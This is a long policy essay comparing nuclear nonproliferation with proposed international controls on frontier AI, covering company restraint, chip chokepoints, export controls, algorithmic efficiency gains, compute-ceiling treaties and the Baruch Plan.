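Competition is the main reason to doubt that such norms will last. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing belief among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no company can do it alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the time of Astra's release that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In War on the Rocks, Gibbons observes that the business depends on distributing models quickly and widely, and she does not think corporate goodwill is a sound policy.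 Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

Both sides have a point, and they are largely discussing different norms. Testing, auditing and giving evaluators access cost a company little compared with the revenue from a new model, and they help its reputation. These practices can spread as companies copy one another. Holding back a model that rivals are about to match is far more expensive, and Anthropic's policy change in February concerned this kind of restraint.

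A norm binds a company when the company gives up something valuable that its rivals are free to take, for reasons other than law, liability or technical trouble. The best candidate for such a norm is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks, had access to the model, although Anthropic had just added 150 organisations. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding the model back from February to June. If he is right, the sacrifice was real, but the estimate is his own, and a company that only feared being blamed for a wave of cyberattacks might have done the same.

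The November delay is harder to assess. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the delay had not yet cost it any sales.

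Anthropic's most clearly costly refusal was over how its AI could be used. It lost a contract with the US Department of Defense because it would not give way over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled it a supply chain risk, which the courts have called unlawful. No developer has yet made a comparable sacrifice by holding back from building a model. That would change in January if Anthropic judged its safeguards inadequate and postponed training again while OpenAI went ahead with a similar model, and if the evaluators inside both companies confirmed this.

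## Control of scarce inputs: fissile material and AI chips

A norm restrains only those who accept it, but control of an essential input can also restrain a government that rejects the norm, as long as few suppliers can provide that input. Such an input is called a chokepoint. Fissile material is a chokepoint for nuclear weapons, and many AI proposals treat advanced chips as the equivalent.

### Why fissile material is hard to get

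Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing it is the hardest step in building a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel. Or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from about 0.7% in natural uranium to around 90% in a typical weapon.

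Uranium enrichment is slow because the isotopes are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. The early method, gaseous diffusion, raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by no more than 0.4% at each stage. Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 means multiplying that ratio by nearly 1,300, which takes at least about 1,800 stages. A diffusion plant therefore needed hundreds or thousands of large compressors and drew about 10,000 watts per square metre, so it was expensive and hard to hide.

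After the gas centrifuge was developed, a state still needed fissile material for a bomb but no longer needed a huge, conspicuous plant to enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall, and each stage typically raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 20 to 50%. Even first-generation machines can reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a catering business, and looks like any other industrial building. Its gas leaks are too faint to detect from more than a few kilometres away.

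Inspectors at least have a clear unit to count, the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into weapon parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Inspectors use these amounts and times to decide how often to visit.

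The IAEA's unit for fissile material, the "significant quantity", is partly a compromise. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change would be politically difficult. But its figures for uranium have stayed the same since 1980, and all parties know what material to weigh.

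### Supplier controls and the Khan network

India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. The next year, seven supplier states began meeting in London to prevent a repeat. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025), the founders wanted to include important suppliers that had not joined the NPT, such as France.

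The group keeps two lists. The first covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and centrifuges. A non-nuclear-weapon state may buy these only if IAEA safeguards cover all its nuclear material. The members added the second list in 1992, after Iraq diverted ordinary industrial imports to its weapons programme. This list covers dual-use goods such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, and each government judges the risk of each sale. Members share information about the sales they refuse, so that a buyer can't simply try the next supplier.

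Nobody checks whether members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply its rules properly, and they have made exceptions for strategic reasons. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, although India had never joined the NPT. Russia and China have claimed disputed exemptions to supply India and Pakistan, respectively. Reitmann adds that members now share less information because relations between several of them have worsened.

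The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan evaded supplier controls first as a buyer and later as a seller. In the 1970s he copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company, then used the designs and his European contacts to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. His network later sold the technology abroad. In February 2004 he confessed to transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea (Lin, *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*).

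The A.Q. Khan network traded steel parts, magnets and electrical gear separately and left the assembly until later, because a complete centrifuge would have alarmed customs officers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). As governments caught on, the network moved manufacturing to countries that drew less suspicion. It agreed to supply Libya with a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which meant buying or machining about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and the network shipped them through Dubai. Authorities seized one shipment in an Italian port in October 2003, and Libya then gave up its programme. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that both Iran and Libya were under IAEA safeguards when they nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants.

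Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of centrifuges that almost any state can now build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials. By his count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that most countries able to build a bomb had stopped short of doing so. If he is right, supplier controls explain little of the restraint since then, and governments' motives explain much more.

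Export controls probably still slowed Iran's centrifuge program by forcing it to buy in secret, though nobody can say by how much. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987 but did not begin testing a complete set of 164 connected machines until 2006. A diplomatic suspension after 2003 explains part of that delay, and poor management may explain another part. Kemp thinks Libya failed more because of its institutions than because it lacked technology. Even so, nineteen years is a long time for a government that started with someone else's designs.

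### Who makes AI chips

The supply chain for AI chips is much narrower than the one for centrifuge parts:

- **Lithography:** ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on silicon.
- **Fabrication:** TSMC in Taiwan made about 90% of advanced AI chips in 2024, according to O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. Its only major competitors were Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.
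- **High-bandwidth memory:** SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this fast memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data.
- **Design:** Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers prefer. Some of its largest customers, including Google, also design their own.
- **Data centres:** Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own many of the largest sites where developers train and run models.

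Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes an AI agreement modelled on the NPT in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He writes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one company, whereas between 6 and 59 companies make each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list. The chip-chain companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He estimates that the chips worth controlling are less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a control regime could leave phones and ordinary computers alone.

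| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No bomb without it | Frontier training needs many of them, but weaker chips can partly substitute and the compute needed for a given ability is falling |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each listed dual-use item | One company at several steps, in a few allied countries |
| Detectability | Reactors and diffusion plants are conspicuous; centrifuge plants are not | Large data centres are conspicuous; boxes of chips are not |
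| Civilian demand | Power reactors mostly run on uranium below weapons grade | High in most of the economy, for the same chips |
| Durability | Usable for decades | Out of date in a few years, or sooner |
| Unit of account | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Operations or chips, with no agreed amount at which danger begins |

Chips are easier to control than fissile material in that they have fewer suppliers, but harder in almost every other way. The most serious difference is civilian demand, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or do harmless work for a hospital or bank that rents them. Nuclear technology has a milder version of this problem, since a centrifuge plant that can fuel one large power reactor could also make enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

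The short useful life of AI chips helps their suppliers. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because a company that stops buying new generations soon falls behind its rivals. That argument assumes the rivals keep upgrading. Under a general halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, nobody would be training on better chips, so an old stock would keep its military or commercial value for longer. Enforcers would therefore have to find smuggled chips, whereas under a denial scheme they could mostly wait for the chips to become outdated.

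Setting a threshold quantity is also much harder for chips than for fissile material. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 3,200 chips would reach the EU's threshold in three months, and 800 chips would reach it in a year. No single number of chips is therefore equivalent to 8 kg of plutonium, because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer.

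The threshold would also need regular revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that regulators still rely on developers' self-reported figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts test new models' capabilities and adjust the limit whenever a model matches the previous best with less compute. That seems sensible, but governments would find it harder to accept a treaty limit that keeps falling than one based on a fixed weight of fissile material.

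### How the chip controls have performed

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and expanded the rules a year later. The restrictions also cover chipmaking equipment, and Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have cooperated. In 2025 Belfield judged the controls mostly successful. He wrote that most assessments found that smuggling was fairly small and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own supply.

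Smuggling was harder to dismiss by November 2026, when a scandal over chips diverted to China helped Bessent get his tighter rules. Estimates of its size are uncertain because, as with nuclear goods, the only known cases are those that were detected. Ansari explains that the controls assume officials can check who is using a chip after its sale and notice when a third country passes it on. They also assume officials can stop a banned customer from renting the same computing power through a cloud service or combining many weaker chips. The controls do not themselves give officials any of these abilities.

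American licensing policy has been erratic, since the Trump administration reopened some chip sales to China. Even a low count of American chips in China would be weak evidence that the controls work, because the Chinese government has itself restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200.

A better measure is how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, which ChinaTalk estimated at six or seven months after four years of controls. This may mean that the controls have done little, or that China would have caught up or overtaken the United States without them. Chinese laboratories also learn from American models, which chip controls do not prevent. The evidence fits the more modest nuclear lesson that supplier controls delay a determined state, but a delay of several months is worth much less than the years by which such controls may have delayed Iran.

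The delay may also shrink as Chinese production grows. Chipmaking today is far harder to master than a 1960s centrifuge, and the companies that dominate the supply chain spent decades and trillions of dollars building their position. But China has much more money and many more engineers than Pakistan or Iran had. According to Kemp, the barrier to building centrifuges had largely disappeared about four decades after the first bomb, and suppliers of AI chips may not keep their advantage that long.

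Suppliers could regain some control after a sale by building checks into the chips. Belfield lists options including location checks that would reveal when a chip had left its approved country, limits on how many chips can work together, and remote switches. But Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed. Meters that count a chip's operations, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. By then China or others may be making enough advanced chips without such checks to undermine the system.

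### Trading chips for restraint

Export controls alone give a country no reason to regulate its AI developers, but Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency, a condition modelled on Article III of the NPT. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again.

Belfield would build the scheme gradually, starting with a registry that records each advanced chip from factory to disposal. At first, reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough. Auditors would then randomly check whether suppliers' chips had gone missing, and later chips would carry security features. Members would withhold chips from outsiders only after these steps. He expects the supplier states to join because, once they had regulated their own developers, they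 would not want to equip a "compute haven" that undercut them.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would also reward members for their restraint. Poorer countries could choose from benefits such as subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. Members would inspect and assess one another, and those that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of their chip and software supply. O'Keefe acknowledges that a country might accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Remote access is safer because the supplier can end it, but that ability worried European governments when the United States suspended access to Fable 5.

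The main political objection is that such schemes lock in a hierarchy among states. Hatz cites a warning by Emery-Xu and colleagues that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear regime. Resentment can also weaken the controls. Wood and colleagues report that some governments presented their acquisition of centrifuges as a protest against permanent inequality. Export controls on chips could similarly make a national chip industry a symbol of independence.

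Recent American policy shows what a hierarchy of access to AI chips might look like. A rule issued at the end of Joe Biden's presidency divided countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia that could not buy the chips, and a large group in between, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule shortly before it was due to take effect. In July 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to prevent them from overtaking it in compute. A Gulf government could reasonably conclude that these conditions were meant to protect the American lead rather than to make AI safer.

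Defenders of supplier controls say the controls restrict very little trade. Reitmann notes that export controls of all kinds cover 2% of the EU's exports, and that governments deny only 0.04%. That defence works less well for chips, because every ambitious country wants the few products on the list. Belfield argues more convincingly that the chip controls already exist and have support from both American parties, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to qualify.

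These schemes are fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the leading countries would have to regulate their own frontier developers too. But enforcing this against the United States would be very difficult. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory refuse to supply American companies, but all four rely on American protection. O'Keefe admits that his plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government racing for military advantage would be tempted to excuse its own companies from the rules.

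Trading chips for restraint is therefore most promising with countries that import chips and cannot realistically make their own, such as the Gulf states. It is harder with China, because the offer will appeal less as China's own chip industry improves.

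## How software, efficiency gains and private developers weaken input controls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. Customs officers can stop a shipment of the chips that provide compute, but algorithms and data are information, which people can copy without removing the original. Better algorithms and data also reduce the number of chips needed for the same result. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover all three inputs, because gains in one could cancel out limits on another.

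Nuclear know-how also spread, but building a weapon still required fissile material. A. Q. Khan's customers still had to build their centrifuges and enrich the uranium. In AI, some kinds of copying let a developer skip most of the expensive training.

### What a developer can get without more chips

Published methods are the hardest input to withdraw. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in an open paper in 2017. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty can restrict future papers, but it can't recall one that thousands of engineers have already read.

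Researchers who change jobs can also take unpublished training methods with them, much as Khan took centrifuge designs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of an Amazon research laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large training budget. Such a small group of experts is easier to track, but a rival would need to recruit only a few of them.

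A limit on training doesn't stop someone who steals a model's weights, because they don't need to train the model. The theft may also go unnoticed because the owner still has its copy, whereas an inspector can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that frontier models' weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Some researchers therefore want data centres to limit how much data can leave. An agreement could require such limits, but they would help only with models that their developers want to keep secret.

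Many developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can control the copies afterwards. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download, and that users could remove their safeguards cheaply with a little extra training. ChinaTalk more recently estimated that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones. Many Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so the estimate is a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag behind the best. The lag could grow if China starts restricting its best models. If it stays the same, an agreement that denied chips to outsiders but let members publish weights would keep a given capability from those outsiders for well under a year.

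Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from the company's Claude models on a large scale. It reports more than 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign and says that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic competes with these developers, but if its accusations are right, a supplier that wants to deny a capability to a foreign laboratory has to watch its own customers as well as its chip exports. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, because it requires a better model to learn from.

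Developers can also get round chip controls by spreading training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains that rules requiring developers to register large data centres could miss such a network. MIRI found this gap in its own draft agreement, which banned such networks but required registration only for clusters above a certain computing speed. A cheat could stay below that speed at every site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory, which MIRI calculates would nearly double a cheat's costs and require five times as many sites. MIRI considers a network that large very unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit every site and any of them could report it. The calculation comes from a simulator that extrapolates beyond the scale of any published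 experiment, so it may not hold for long.

A ceiling on training also doesn't limit what developers do with a finished model. They can often improve its results by using more computing power on each problem, and this is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the prices of open models that, apart from cheaper hardware, the efficiency of running a model improves about threefold a year. Scher and colleagues left the running of existing models mostly unrestricted because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement soon became outdated, and less than a year later more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked for tools to slow automated AI research.

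### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually measure these gains together, as the yearly fall in the training compute a developer needs to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper used data on 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

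Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold fall, with results ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data, and its author expects about twentyfold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author guesses tenfold and thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

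The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, while the MIRI figure includes later stages that teach a model to reason. MIRI also measured how fast other developers match an ability that one developer has already reached. Catching up can be quicker than getting there first, because followers can distil the leader's model and already know that the goal is possible. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a treaty that denies an ability to outsiders.

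The data are also poor. Many companies keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top of the tests that researchers use to compare them, so trend lines often rest on a handful of models. In MIRI's data, the compute needed fell about twofold a year at one level of ability and about 30,000-fold at another. Some studies also assume that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given time. An earlier paper by the Epoch AI researcher made this assumption, and he now accepts that it may have inflated his estimate of the growth rate as much as ninefold. Developers also make progress look faster when they tune their models to the tests.

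A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its method unreliable for these reasons, but still predicted that the compute needed for one particular test score would fall about thirteenfold in a year, although that would probably overstate the real gain. The estimates vary too widely for a treaty to specify a rate, but hardly anyone in this debate expects the compute requirement to stay constant.

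*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured efficiency gain came from switching from an older design to the transformer and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. In very small training runs, all the changes the study tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of about eight, but at the scale of large runs in 2023 the transformer alone would have cut it by a factor of about 350. If that is right, a ceiling on compute would also slow efficiency gains, because developers could no longer move up to the scales where the savings are largest.

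Epoch AI warns that this result extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the runs it describes. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to better data. A ceiling on training compute would therefore probably slow the fall in the compute requirement, but developers could still improve their data.

### What a fixed ceiling allows two years later

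The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would own more than that by accident.

Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and take about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with a small hidden cluster therefore seems unlikely to exceed it.

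Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After two years, a developer needs a ninth as much compute to match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the same 16 chips can do the work in about 200 days. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the work takes about 50 days. The developer would still be breaking the rule on approval, but inspectors would have weeks or months to notice instead of years.

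The drafters assume a faster chip, one that uses lower-precision arithmetic and runs at half of the H100's top speed, so 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years instead of five. The table shows both versions and adds a tenfold rate to match the Epoch AI author's guess.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 16 chips, two years on | Same, at the drafters' chip speed | Ceiling that would hold ability constant, two years on | Years until a 10²² FLOP run matches 10²⁴ today |
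|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 2 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | Never |
| Threefold | 200 days | 81 days | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 50 days | 20 days | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 2.6 |
| Tenfold | 18 days | 7 days | 10²² FLOP | 2.0 |

The last column is the most troubling for a long halt. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, so within two to four years anyone could legally build what the agreement was meant to ban, unless its managers had lowered the limits by then. The IAEA has kept its figures for uranium since 1980, but a compute treaty could become nearly useless if its limits stayed the same for even five years.

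The draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, so they try to prevent large improvements to them. But when the agreement began, 16 unmonitored chips running at the speed the drafters assume could reach this ceiling in 73 days, so the limit would depend on catching cheats from the start.

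This does not mean that 16 chips are dangerous now. Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 were ordinary products, and the drafters set the ceiling low to leave a margin. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the 16-chip limit is twice what the book called clearly safe, but probably still safe for some time. Nobody knows how large the margin is, and efficiency gains reduce it.

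### Lower limits and banned research

The draft lets the head of its technical body lower a ceiling immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The earlier version gave this decision to a majority of a 15-member council. Two governments can act faster than fifteen when they agree, but under the newer rule either one can end a reduction by withholding approval, which returns the ceiling to a level that offers less protection than it once did. Either government might want to do so because each reduction would make more of its companies' ordinary work illegal.

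Scher and colleagues would also restrict research to slow the efficiency gains. They admit that this is normally a bad idea. But steady progress would eventually let people build dangerous AI on home computers, which they don't think governments should monitor. An advance on the scale of the transformer could undermine the agreement with little warning, and an approach to AI quite different from today's might need far less compute.

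The draft restricts research into:

- training methods that would greatly increase general ability or reduce the compute needed for it;
- ways of training outside monitored sites;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

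Training runs that need approval could use only methods on an official list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before a run started. The list would also help enforce the research ban, because an unfamiliar method in someone's training code would suggest that they had been doing forbidden research.

Governments would monitor researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in the riskiest organisations. This is manageable for the few thousand people at the leading companies, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

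The cited precedents are mixed. After the Cold War, an international centre gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills, which seems a sensible model for AI researchers whose work becomes illegal. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But the courts never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. The United States also restricted encryption as a military technology until 1996, but strong encryption spread anyway.

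The research limits would probably work best on large companies and universities, where most people want legal jobs and publish what they do. They would do less to stop a secret government programme. But without limits on research, the limits on chips would have to keep tightening until they covered equipment that ordinary people own.

### Governments must first bind their own companies

The NPT's drafters dealt with weapons programmes that governments ran. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that signed an AI treaty would make promises about companies that had not agreed to it, and would need new laws to keep those promises.

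Governments have used domestic law to apply treaties to private companies before. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its chemical companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A government that expected to be held responsible for a disastrous model would have more reason to supervise the company that built it.

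Governments already station inspectors permanently at some private sites. Every commercial nuclear power station in the United States has two resident inspectors, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless an inspector is present. Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep their large data centres and accept monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. If the American government took the chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

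According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors who paid for that capacity would lose heavily if a compute ceiling left it idle, so they would presumably lobby against one. Developers also have a commercial incentive to make their models widely available, according to AI Frontiers. Nuclear weapons laboratories did not need customers, so states could keep the bomb secret without ruining them.

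Private ownership helps a treaty in one way, because companies must obey the law of the country where they operate and a government can stop them without threatening a war. When the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company switched off two models for everyone rather than disobey. The legal power to bind American developers largely exists, but it is less clear whether a government would use it to slow companies that it regards as a national asset. A rival country would also have to judge whether a company that breached the treaty had acted alone or whether its government had deliberately ignored the breach.

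### What diffusion defeats and what it leaves possible

Despite all this copying, few organisations can work at the frontier. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Leaders also benefit from better methods. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer that also multiplies its compute by five can do 15 times as much, while a rival with a fixed stock of chips can do only three times as much. The rival still can't build this year's best model, though it can soon copy last year's. Frontier work also remains in a few countries, at data centres that are hard to hide.

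Whether that concentration is enough depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. If governments fear that one country will gain a decisive lead, the newest systems matter most, and only a handful of companies have to comply. If they fear that a model will help amateurs make a biological weapon, the danger begins at a fixed level of ability and remains after the leading companies move on to better models. AI Frontiers observes that even the oldest nuclear bomb gives its owner enormous power, but the value of AI depends more on how good it is. That is probably true of military and economic competition, but not of a model that can already explain how to start an epidemic.

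Input controls can hold back a given AI ability for about log(C/F) ÷ log(g) years after someone first reaches it, where C is the compute it first took, F is the smallest training run that inspectors can reliably catch, and g is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first takes 10²⁷ FLOP and inspectors can reliably catch any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed about a tenth of that first figure by early 2026. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a cheat can get under the inspectors' limit after about six years. If it falls sixfold a year, that takes about four years. If limits on research slow the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the controls last about 17 years.

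These figures assume that nobody publishes or steals the weights, which would end the period at once. F is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips quite easily, but that the search becomes very hard below 100. But *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about a 2026 paper on catching hidden chips, quotes the paper's warning that nobody can fully rule out secret sites with even 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The post suggests that every such policy stops working below some size of training run.

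Because of diffusion, therefore, no agreement can permanently keep a fixed capability from outsiders, which is roughly what the NPT promised to do with the bomb. The chip agreements that Belfield and O'Keefe propose could still keep non-members some way behind the frontier, as long as members kept updating what they withheld and stopped publishing the weights of their best models. But these agreements could not stop non-members from eventually reaching a level of capability that is dangerous even when it is behind the frontier.

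An agreement to slow the frontier is less vulnerable to efficiency gains, because it binds the few developers who can reach new capabilities first. It would also slow followers, since they learn much from the leaders' models. A compute ceiling alone might hold for several years, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Their plan therefore depends on its limits on research, which are the part governments have the least experience enforcing.

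Buying a few years could be worthwhile if governments used them to prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway, such as by strengthening defences against epidemics and cyberattacks. The longer they wait to impose controls, the less time they would gain. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper on how states may lose the option to govern AI the longer they delay. Open weights are the clearest example, because once a developer has published a dangerous model, a later treaty can restrict improvements to it but can't recall it.

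## Limits between the leading powers, and how they would be checked

An agreement to slow frontier AI development would have to bind the leading countries, which the NPT never did. The evidence on whether leading countries will restrain themselves comes from other negotiations, mostly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia.

### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

The Baruch Plan failed largely because neither side would be the first to make itself vulnerable. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would dispose of its bombs, but only after the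 controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first outlaw the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls.

Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm with no means of checking that nobody else was building a weapon. The commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have refused any terms that left him without one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

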